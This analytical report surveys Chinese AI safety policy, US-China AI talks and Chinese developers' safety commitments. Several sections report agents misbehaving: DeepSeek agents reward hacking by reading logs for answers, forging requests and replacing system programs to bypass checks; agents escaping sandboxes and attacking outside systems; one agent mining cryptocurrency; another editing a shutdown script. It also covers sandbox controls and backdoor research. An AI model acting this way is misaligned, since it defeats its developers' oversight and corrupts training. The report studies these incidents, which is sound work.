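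The Third Plenum's call for a system to oversee AI safety came between the two. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI examined the official study materials for that meeting, which Xi co-edited with other top leaders. In her 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, she reported that the materials emphasise forward-looking prevention and refer favourably to the European Union's AI law, the international safety summits and some American standards. She considered the plenum one of the strongest public signs of concern among China's top leaders. None of these statements includes a threshold, a test or a penalty, so officials have to set them.

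China's leaders have also discussed the subject with the United States. Chinese and American teams talked about AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, Xi and Donald Trump met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected the next exchange by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said Xi had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

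On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Direct alerts would be useful because an escaped AI agent could reach Chinese servers long before diplomats had worked out whom to contact.

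The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short notice, says they agreed on minimum guardrails but lists none, so it deserves little weight.

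Bessent described the most concrete result the next day. He told the American channel CNBC that Trump and Xi both wanted people to take part in any military decision that uses AI, and that no AI should launch a major military action on its own. AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, this commitment is broader than the one Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024, which concerned nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain how either country would check that the other was complying.

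It is unclear whether officials also compared their testing methods in Shenzhen, whether the summit counted as the exchange due by November, or whether the incident channel works yet. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. TC260 counts such controls as a safety risk. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi and Trump were due to meet again in Miami in December.

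### Dangers that arise before release

Most of these measures concern AI systems already in use, but a system can be dangerous before anyone sells it, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Ng lists three sets of binding rules in China, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, and says they have focused on social stability and data security. A company files its model and assesses its safety shortly before launch. By then it has finished training the model and may have used it for months to write the company's software. If it never offers the model to the public, it does not have to file. Yet the self-improvement that TC260 warns about would happen mainly inside companies, where one generation of models helps to build the next.

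Weng Chunlu (翁, 2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, the party's training academy, makes a similar criticism in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"). He argues that existing controls cover only processes and results, and neglect both whoever or whatever is acting and the effects on later generations. He warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident" and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems that can tolerate a failure.

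Defenders of the official approach can reply that regulators already know about this. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes models that broke out of isolation to raise their test scores and intruded into real outside systems. It assigns responsibility to model developers as well as sellers and users, and it includes safety guidelines for research and development. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, told an audience on 1 September that frontier models escaping their sandboxes called for particular vigilance, according to CNA.

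They can also point out that the government could build on existing rules. Ng suggests that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could add the subject to the safety assessment that companies already submit. But guidance can lose content when it is turned into a rule. In February 2024 TC260 advised companies to watch for deception, self-replication and self-modification, without saying how to test for them. When the committee drafted a national standard from that document in May, it left these long-term risks out.

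Adding questions to the form would not be enough, because companies would still fill it in at launch. Regulators would need an earlier trigger, and Google DeepMind's own policy has one. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the policy's third version. Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks* reports that once a model reaches certain critical capabilities, the company reviews the case for its safety before large-scale internal use as well as before public launch. A voluntary policy is weaker than a law, but this one suggests that a rule for internal use is workable. The CAC could require a filing at the same point, or at the start of a large training run, as the scientists in Beijing wanted in 2024.

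The reply shows that China could govern the stages before launch and that its officials see why they might need to, but it does not show that they already do. For now, the guidance covers training, while the binding obligations Ng describes begin at launch.

This matters little for a badly designed shopping agent, which its maker can withdraw and repair, but a great deal for an open-weight model. TC260 itself notes that users can remove such a model's safeguards. Wen's dynamic balance depends on regulators tightening the requirements as they learn more, which they can no longer do once the developer has published the weights.

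## The view that the alarm is exaggerated or serves American interests

Some Chinese scientists, executives and commentators think that Americans exaggerate the danger of AI, or raise it when doing so serves their interests. Their reasons differ and do not depend on one another. Some think that today's methods will not produce AGI, so a takeover is remote. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, suspects that Chinese models are still too weak to show the risks Americans report. State newspapers argue that slowing down would preserve America's lead.

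### Parrots and crows

Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is one of the best-known Chinese critics of large language models. In a 2017 essay he contrasted a parrot, which repeats phrases it has heard many times without understanding them, with a crow that drops nuts on the road for cars to crack. The crow learns to do this at a crossing, where it can safely collect the food when the traffic stops. It works this out without being taught and from little data. Zhu wants AI that works like the crow, with "small data" and "big tasks".

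If language models learn patterns in text rather than causes, more text and more chips will only make them better at imitating text. To take over, an AI system would have to act for months in situations that no text describes, against people who keep changing their defences. On this view, a takeover would depend most on handling unfamiliar situations, which is the ability present methods are worst at producing.

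This is a reasonable argument against expecting a takeover soon, but it applies less to AGI itself, which Zhu's institute exists to build. He wants to build it by another route and give it values. If he succeeds, people will still have to ask whether they can control it.

The argument is also weaker against loss of control. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state tabloid Global Times, described the July break-in at Hugging Face in a column, *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* ("America tried to suffocate China and suddenly lost its own breath"). Hu (胡, 2026) wrote that about 700 agents broke out of isolation, exchanged 70,000 messages on a board they had set up, and attacked outside systems together. Even if the agents were recombining hacking techniques from their training data, as a defender of the parrot comparison could say, they still broke into a company.

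"Present methods" also keep changing. A model without general intelligence might still help researchers find the missing method, and TC260's warning about self-accelerating AI suggests that this has begun.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs work on robots and other embodied AI at a Shenzhen research institute, makes a more modest criticism. He once worked with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Liu says technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. He argues that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" if people believe its product will decide the future of civilisation, which makes it more valuable and harder to compete with. But he also says people should take the long-term risks seriously.

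Jensen Huang, head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* ("Huawei's Xu responds to American peers' call to slow AI development"). This is false, since Zeng Yi signed a statement on extinction in 2023 and Andrew Yao has signed several on loss of control. Huang also has a commercial interest in the matter, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

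### Eric Xu and the risks Chinese developers cannot feel

At Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, a reporter asked Xu what Huawei thought of such calls. Xu replied that American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they might be perceiving a kind of risk that Chinese developers cannot. The Chinese may therefore have to go faster until they "could also feel the risks", he said, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026). He also called for a balance between driving development and managing risk.

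Huawei published its own account on 5 October. According to IT之家, Xu also says in it that Chinese progress is relatively transparent because most Chinese models are open. He adds that once Chinese developers catch up, they may come to feel the same way as the leading American developers. Some reports made him sound more certain than he was. Stan (2026) notes in *‘Speed up their pace’* that the New York Post reported that Chinese researchers *must* go faster, while Reuters used "maybe" and "may need to".

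Xu has a point, because some dangers appear only in capable models. If a laboratory's models cannot find a flaw in a test environment, its engineers do not know whether that environment would contain a model that can. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thinks people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts, since progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. Xu allows that the Americans may know something he doesn't, and he does not accuse them of inventing the danger.

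His conclusion is much less convincing than his premise. Chinese developers could learn from other people's accidents instead of waiting for their own. OpenAI said that same week that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. If only American companies know how advanced their models are, the obvious remedy is for them to tell others. Speeding up development to gain experience of a risk is also a poor plan, because the first serious accident might be irreversible.

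Chinese models may not even need to improve faster to catch up with the agents of July 2026. In a second column, Hu repeats a common estimate that they are only three to six months behind. If that is right, they would reach that level between October 2026 and January 2027. Xu could answer that such estimates compare released models, while American companies keep stronger ones to themselves.

Some Chinese developers already seem to see the risks. In The Korea Times, Catherine Thorbecke argues that both countries would be wrong to accelerate. She cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that describes agents' behaviour as "untrustworthy". She also reports Qian's view that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realise, partly because its researchers use different terms for it. China could therefore be closer to the danger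 than either country thinks, even if it is behind the United States.

Huawei has a commercial interest in AI development because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models. Reuters attributes its large share of a $50 billion chip market to American export controls. Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet demand, so faster development would not immediately increase its sales, though it would sustain demand.

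The company's own forecast of as many as 900 billion active agents worldwide by 2035 is a reason for caution. If one in a billion were out of control at any moment, that would be 900 agents.

### The editorials and the ministry

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The party newspaper Beijing Daily (2026) used the same phrase that day in the headline *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* ("Taking aim at Chinese AI: America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script").

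According to the summary in HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本* ("Anthropic calls for slower AI; Global Times sees a Cold War script"), Global Times accepted that rapid progress in AI has brought a real risk of loss of control, which all humanity shares. It argued that cutting China out of global AI development would make this risk worse.

On 14 September a China Daily editorial said the American executives wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It described the proposed coordination as "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The editorial also called for China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and presented the planned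 talks on AI safety as an opportunity.

The same day, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized what English reports translate as "fearmongering". His Chinese words, quoted by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (2026) in *狠踩大陸AI發展？* ("Trampling on mainland AI?"), are closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Reuters had asked him about both the call to slow down and the claim that a Chinese lead in AI could threaten national security, so he may have been complaining about people who call China a threat rather than people who fear AI.

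Guo's remarks on 15 September fit that reading. He asked for safeguards against AI getting out of control and said that "no single country or enterprise" could develop effective solutions alone, ETV Bharat reports. He was objecting to rivalry and to rules made without China, and the ministry's position does not support the claim that loss of control is a fantasy.

On 13 September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to the country's critical information infrastructure, according to CNA. His concern was attack rather than AI takeover, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that Americans exaggerate what their models can do.

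### Slowing down as containment

Chinese commentators soon extended the accusation to Americans who opposed a slowdown. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argued that officials who refuse a moratorium want to preserve American dominance, while companies that ask for one want to stop rivals from catching up. He said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). If both speeding up and slowing down count as containment, no American policy could be evidence against the accusation. In July, Global Times' *Who is bringing geopolitics into global discourse on AI?* had even attributed to a "Cold War mindset" a set of measures that included a bill requiring a "kill switch" in America's own most powerful systems.

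Li Yuhua makes a more careful version of this argument in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* ("Behind America's AI slowdown, a Hongmen banquet for China"), an essay on the business site Huxiu. At the banquet at Hongmen, in 206 BC, the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. Li (李, 2026) expects the United States to invite China to a joint slowdown and blame it for endangering the world if it declines. If China accepts, Li argues, the agreement will need model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification. American companies already have standards for these, which could become the world's standards and limit how far China can catch up.

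Li also asks what each American company would gain from a slowdown. Anthropic could turn its safety work into an industry standard and profit as a kind of referee. OpenAI would get a break from an expensive contest to build data centres, and Elon Musk's company would get time to catch up. But these interests conflict, because a slowdown that let Musk's company catch up with the leaders could let Chinese companies catch up too, unless something else held them back.

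Export controls are the best evidence for the Chinese suspicion that alarm about AI serves American interests. Since 2023 they have restricted Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Reuters. Amodei wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. He is open about the aim, writing that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that Global Times quotes.

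The US government has given China another reason for suspicion. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it demanded that Anthropic stop all foreign nationals from using two of its advanced models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere.

Still, someone who sincerely fears AI could also want the controls. If American laboratories slow down alone, their lead limits how much time they have to work on safety, and the controls could lengthen that lead. Amodei also fears that China might agree to slow down and then cheat. So the controls can be both a safety measure and a means of containment, and they harm Chinese companies that can't get chips, even if the motive is partly good.

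Some people in Chinese technology circles see the call as an effort to protect humanity, according to Hu's second column, *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn the AI slowdown into a cage for China"; 胡, 2026). Hu does not name them, but he says he respects them and believes that Amodei does want to reduce the risk. He objects that Amodei also wants to hold China back. Xu was asked directly about the American calls, and the published accounts of his answer do not mention containment. Liu sees commercial motives in the "China threat" but wants common safety rules, "ensuring that humans retain ultimate control, regardless of who develops it".

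### Whether a self-serving warning can be true

An American company's interest in a slowdown is a reason to check its warnings against evidence from people who do not share that interest. Some of that evidence comes from TC260, a Chinese committee that counts American chip controls as a danger and has no reason to protect America's lead. It published its own warning about recursive self-improvement on the day China Daily alleged a coordinated play. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* points out that Amodei's essay also cites recursive self-improvement.

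The editorials therefore give readers reason to distrust the American remedy, but hardly any reason to think the danger is small. Hu goes further than most of the people he criticises, claiming that American AI is becoming self-aware and shows signs of betraying humanity. He considers this an American problem because, in his view, American AI is an oversized brain without a body, likely to cause trouble out of boredom, while Chinese AI has useful work in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals. But boredom does not explain why an agent would escape from a test, and an agent that escaped control inside a power grid could do more harm than one confined to a laboratory.

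The Global Times editorial *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026) discusses a New York Times commentary that says Americans treat AI like nuclear weapons, while the Chinese treat it like nuclear power, to be shared and sold. The editorial calls the comparison imprecise but helpful. The comparison is a good argument against monopoly, but it doesn't show that the alarm is exaggerated, since governments inspect nuclear power stations closely because an accident in one country can contaminate others.

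### What an even-handed slowdown would require

Trump says that China would benefit from restricting AI, while Chinese newspapers say that America would. Either could be right, depending on the terms. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and both countries normally advance at the same speed. The table uses illustrative numbers to show the effect of four kinds of slowdown over a year, in months of normal progress.

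| Terms | American progress | Chinese progress | Chinese lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only American developers halve their speed | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Both halve their speed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both halve their speed, and chip controls halve China's again | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Nobody may go beyond the present American level | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Trump's complaint fits the first case, though China would catch up more slowly than the table shows, because followers learn from the leader and would have less to copy. The Chinese complaint fits the next two cases. Even if both countries slow down equally, China's lag lasts longer, because at half speed it takes a year to make up six months of progress. Only a ceiling restrains the leader while letting the others catch up, so American companies would like it least.

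Fair terms would also have to deal with the objections that Xu and Li raise:

- Inspectors would examine the models that American companies use internally as well as the ones they sell.
- Both countries would write the tests, so that one country's industry standards did not become everyone's rules.
- Washington would ease its chip controls as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping its side of the agreement.

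The last condition would be the hardest to arrange. The United States would give up chips it could not easily get back, in exchange for compliance that China could end at any time. China would have to let foreigners count its chips, which would show them how far behind it was.

Li says Amodei compares a speed limit on frontier AI to the US-Soviet strategic arms talks. That precedent is more encouraging than Li suggests. In 1972 the two countries agreed to freeze their missile launchers at unequal numbers, with more on the Soviet side. The United States could accept having fewer partly because it led in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. China is behind in chips, but Hu boasts that it has ample electricity and cheaper models, so it too might accept a disadvantage in one area.

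Some Americans do want China involved. On the day of Xu's remarks, the congressman Ro Khanna asked Chinese laboratories to help control the pace of frontier AI development, according to Stan. Chinese scientists had already helped to draft a possible basis for an agreement, the red lines that Yao, Xue Lan and others signed in Beijing in 2024. Most of these limit what AI systems can do rather than how fast developers can advance, so they would stop the leading developer first, which in 2026 is American.

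## What Chinese AI developers have said and promised

In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a paper about the computers on which DeepSeek trains its agents, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that agents may damage files, use up resources and interfere with the system around them. "Agent execution is untrustworthy," they write. The paper has more than 130 authors, and the last one listed is Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. It was submitted two days after Eric Xu of Huawei wondered aloud whether Chinese developers could yet feel the risks that Americans describe.

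Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his warning that month as an essay for the general public, while DeepSeek's engineers put theirs in a long report on computing infrastructure, between the sections on storage and implementation.

### DeepSeek and AGI

Liang, who made his money from a hedge fund, has said since DeepSeek's early days that its goal is AGI. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves (暗涌), he said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. He considered mathematics and programming a natural testing ground for AGI because, like Go, they let a program check its own answers and so teach itself.

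In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng met investors for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in a closed meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?"; 李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. Huxiu, which also published the text, warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and that software transcribed the recording without identifying the speakers. The gist is probably reliable, but individual words and numbers may not be.

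Liang described AI's progress as a staircase. Last year's step was models that write out their reasoning before answering, and this year's is agents. According to Huxiu's summary, the next steps are continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training, then a "singularity" at which models improve themselves, and finally robots. Recursive self-improvement is therefore two steps away in DeepSeek's plan. The scientists who drew the Beijing red lines in 2024 wanted to forbid it unless people expressly agree and take part, so DeepSeek could follow both only if its researchers stayed involved.

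Liang also talked a great deal about restraint (克制), by which he meant financial restraint. He said AI might one day account for a tenth of the world's economic output, and that history would abandon any company that tried to keep it all. DeepSeek therefore sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he considers a reasonable profit. This restraint would not slow the company down, and Liang thinks it makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. Huxiu's summary has headings for vision, roadmap, commercial strategy, competition and chips, and management, but none for safety.

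A shortage of chips slows DeepSeek down. Liang called computing power the biggest constraint, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Huxiu's summary puts the company's chip holdings at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders have.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked text, portrays Liang as having a sincere and very personal worldview in which advanced machine intelligence is the only problem worth solving now. If this is accurate, he has less reason than most founders to rush out a product for revenue, but he would also be harder to persuade to stop.

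### What DeepSeek has published about safety

In its technical report on DeepSeek-V2, an early model, DeepSeek named alignment with human values as its ultimate objective. But it did not discuss testing the model against any safety benchmark, as Concordia AI pointed out in May 2024. DeepSeek also released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, without a detailed safety evaluation.

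In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 by DeepSeek's team, who had added information about safety in response to reviewers. They acknowledge that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous answers, that its better reasoning makes those answers more practical to carry out, and that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections. They rate the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and higher when DeepSeek's "risk control system" screens conversations from outside the model.

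Most of this evaluation tests R1's answers, in many languages and under attempts to trick it. A model that refuses to help a criminal might still break out of a test environment when it has tools and a task to finish, so the evaluation provides little evidence about loss of control.

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was very positive about AI as a technology but negative about what it could do to society. He expected people to start losing their jobs to AI within five to ten years. Within ten to twenty years, he said, AI might do the rest of people's work, and technology companies would then have to act as society's defenders.

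Chen was worried about AI taking people's work rather than power over them. But taking over the work could give AI that power, since people who no longer know how to run a bank or a power grid would find it hard to overrule the AI systems running it.

### What "untrustworthy" means

DeepSeek trains its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can run programs and edit files without affecting other systems. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. One unit of the sandbox platform, with about 160 machines, runs about 3 million sandboxes a day.

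This method rewards any cheating that the scoring program doesn't detect. If an agent is asked to write software and copies a finished version it finds, its work passes the tests, and training makes it more likely to look for finished versions next time. Researchers call this reward hacking. Huang and colleagues cite two papers for the idea, including one with Amodei as first author.

DeepSeek's agents searched system logs for leftover answers. They tried to forge requests from users and to replace a basic system program to bypass checks. They also scanned the network for places that might hold the code they were supposed to write. After DeepSeek restricted their access to files and communication channels, one agent tried to get around the restriction by an obscure route, damaging the file system and forcing it to shut down.

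Other failures were accidents. One agent searched every file on its machine and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another was supposed to attack a separate machine but ran the attack inside its own sandbox, which crashed. A third started a command that prints text endlessly, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of it.

Huang and colleagues use "untrustworthy" roughly as security engineers use "untrusted", to describe a program whose behavior they can't guarantee. The word covers both agents that cheat and agents that make mistakes, and it does not imply that either has hidden aims. An agent can cheat without self-awareness if cheating raises its score, as in the case of the hospital agent that had reason to edit a shutdown script.

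The press made the paper sound more alarming. In a Bloomberg column that Newsday reprinted, Catherine Thorbecke presents "untrustworthy" as a blunt warning. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek披露智能体训练平台 提升效率并降低失控风险* ("DeepSeek discloses agent training platform to raise efficiency and lower the risk of loss of control") describes the cheating and damage as 失控, loss of control. That term is too strong for most of the incidents, which engineers could detect and respond to. The agent that damaged the file system comes closest to loss of control, because it was trying to defeat a restriction people had just imposed, but the damage was to DeepSeek's own training system.

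DeepSeek now controls which files and channels an agent can use, even when the agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox. Each task has a list of outside services the agent may contact, and a filter blocks the rest. Huang and colleagues say that these controls solve only part of the problem and that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour.

Their experiments test the platform's speed and its use of memory and processors, but not how well the controls against misbehaviour work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often agents cheat or how many attempts succeed. At 3 million sandboxes a day, a problem that occurs in one sandbox in a million would occur three times a day.

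Several features that DeepSeek built for efficiency also affect human control:

- When another job needs the chips, the platform can freeze every agent in a training run. Engineers could use the same command on agents that misbehave, but any new request to a frozen sandbox wakes it up again, so the pause is not a lock.
- Agents can set up projects and grant permissions through the same system that people use. They cannot give away more than they hold themselves, which limits how much power they can gain this way.
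- Agents build environments in which DeepSeek trains other agents, because people could not build enough by hand. DeepSeek gives the builders separate accounts and removes their leftover data, so that answers do not leak to the agents that train there later.

The last of these is a modest form of recursive self-improvement. DeepSeek's researchers still check the quality of what the builders make.

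*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on the platform, lists containing misbehaviour "by increasingly capable agents" among the main bottlenecks. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to fix this, because cheating spoils the training and crashes waste expensive computing time. The incentive is weaker for misbehaviour that does the company no commercial harm. For example, an agent that did its task properly and then copied itself to another machine would still get a full score.

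### Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that the company's main goal was AGI. At its cloud conference in Hangzhou that September, he called AGI a certainty and only the beginning. He said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in every area. In the three stages he described, AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by improving itself.

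Wu treated self-improvement as a stage to reach rather than a danger. He spoke at length about the possible benefits of superintelligence, including cures for diseases, new materials, cleaner energy and interstellar travel, and about Alibaba's plan to spend at least 380 billion yuan on infrastructure over three years. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so his forecast also promoted its business. TC260, the official standards committee, later listed self-improvement among its reasons for vigilance.

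Alibaba's researchers have studied AI risks more closely. In December 2023 the company published a report on how to make models withstand attacks, build human values into them and watermark their output. In September 2025 the team behind its Qwen models released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that filter content by labeling prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. Around the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba reported an incident closer to loss of control, in which an agent in training started to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

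Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, sounded less hurried than Wu. In May 2023 he compared AI to the industrial revolution and said that, over such a long period of change, it mattered little who brought out the light bulb a month earlier. In January 2024 Tencent published a report with a full chapter on aligning large models with human values. The report noted that OpenAI was allocating resources to "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI that is more capable than its supervisors. According to Concordia AI, the Alibaba and Tencent reports were the first major reports from Chinese developers to explore the risks of frontier AI in any depth.

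Researchers at Tencent's WeChat and Peking University have also planted backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools, with considerable success. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a system misbehave only when it meets a particular input. The research concerns human attackers, but an agent that behaves well until it meets its trigger would pass ordinary tests whether or not a person had planted the trigger.

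Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in a speech in Beijing in May 2023 that countries with advanced AI needed to work together to stop strong AI from getting out of control. He added that a country had to be at the table before it could help write the rules, so he also saw the danger as a reason to keep building. A year later, in Paris, he said that AGI was more than ten years away and that his worry was that AI was not improving fast enough.

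In April 2024, Baidu's security team wrote about red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The team treated it mainly as a way to comply with Chinese content rules, but also discussed how testers had examined GPT-4 for alignment problems, disinformation and help with biological weapons.

ByteDance set up its Seed research team in 2023 to work towards general intelligence. Li Hang, its head of research, signed the Beijing red lines in a personal capacity, so his signature does not commit the company. ByteDance's Responsible AI team has studied watermarking and "unlearning", or making a trained model forget particular material. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, listed one of the team's unlearning papers among the year's best safety work. Unlearning could remove knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, but it would do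 less to stop an agent that works out for itself how to get around a restriction. ByteDance did some of its safety research in the United States, so that research may not show what the company's developers in China do.

### Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

Zhipu says it wants AGI that benefits humanity. Its leaders have gone further than those of any other Chinese developer in endorsing warnings about loss of control. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the statement from Venice.

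Zhipu's early safety publications were narrower than those statements. In a paper on training its ChatGLM models with human feedback, Zhipu concentrated on making them do what users intend, and used "safety" to mean avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content. Tang said he was working on superalignment and wanted AI that could reflect on its own behaviour, but according to Concordia, Zhipu had not published any research on superalignment by May 2024.

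Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has pursued AGI since Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023. It published a short safety evaluation with Kimi K2 in July 2025. The evaluation used an automated tool to attack K2 and several other Chinese open-weight models with prompts about crime, misinformation, privacy and security, some of them disguised. Like DeepSeek's evaluation of R1, it covered the models' answers rather than their behavior as agents. Thorbecke mentions that the American company Frontier Security found a later model, Kimi K3, exploiting a loophole in its sandbox.

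MiniMax also says it is working towards AGI, under the slogan "Intelligence with Everyone". At the World AI Conference in July 2025 its founder, Yan Junjie, argued that no single company would monopolise AI, partly because companies align their models with different goals. One model behaves like a reliable programmer, for example, while another is better at emotional conversation. Alignment in this sense is a matter of product design. It lowers the risk of one company holding too much power, but it does not help if all the companies have trouble keeping their agents inside the limits they set.

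### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only signatory from mainland China at the time. MiniMax and Lee Kai-Fu's start-up, 01.AI, joined later.

Signatories promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to explain how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The promise not to develop such a model covers the period before launch, when China's binding rules require little. Each company also agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

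None of the three Chinese companies had published one when the Paris summit opened. Some Western signatories missed the deadline too. A company can have internal rules it doesn't publish, but the promise was useful largely because outsiders could check it. Without published thresholds, nobody outside Zhipu could tell whether one of its models had crossed one.

### The Industry Alliance commitments

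In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of AI safety commitments issued by the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). Four central government departments oversee the alliance, which works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

The companies promised to manage risks throughout a model's life and to test models by red-teaming. They also promised to protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety measures, and support research into the safety of newer systems such as agents. The signatories included several large developers that had not signed in Seoul. But these promises are easier to keep than those made in Seoul, because the companies did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to hold back a model that crossed them.

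DeepSeek released R1 weeks after signing the alliance's commitments and published a detailed safety evaluation in *Nature* eight months after the release. The company may have tested R1 thoroughly before releasing it. If so, it kept its promise to test but was slow to keep its promise to be open. It was more open in 2026, when it described agents that cheat and crash machines, which was more than the alliance's text strictly required.

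The alliance's early approach to safety testing was rather different from what DeepSeek's engineers later needed. A benchmark from its safety committee dealt mostly with content and data, but it also tested for two signs of AI "consciousness": appeals for rights and "anti-humanity tendencies". An agent that reads the logs to find the answers would do well on both tests. Concordia, which reported on the benchmark in 2024, advised the committee as its deputy chief expert.

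The companies' promises are voluntary, but the government's role makes them harder for the companies to ignore. Singer and colleagues report that China's leaders invited Liang to meet Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping after R1 came out. A company with that much official attention would not want regulators to find that it had broken its word. However, regulators would have difficulty checking whether a company had kept a promise as vague as to "strengthen" or "support" something.

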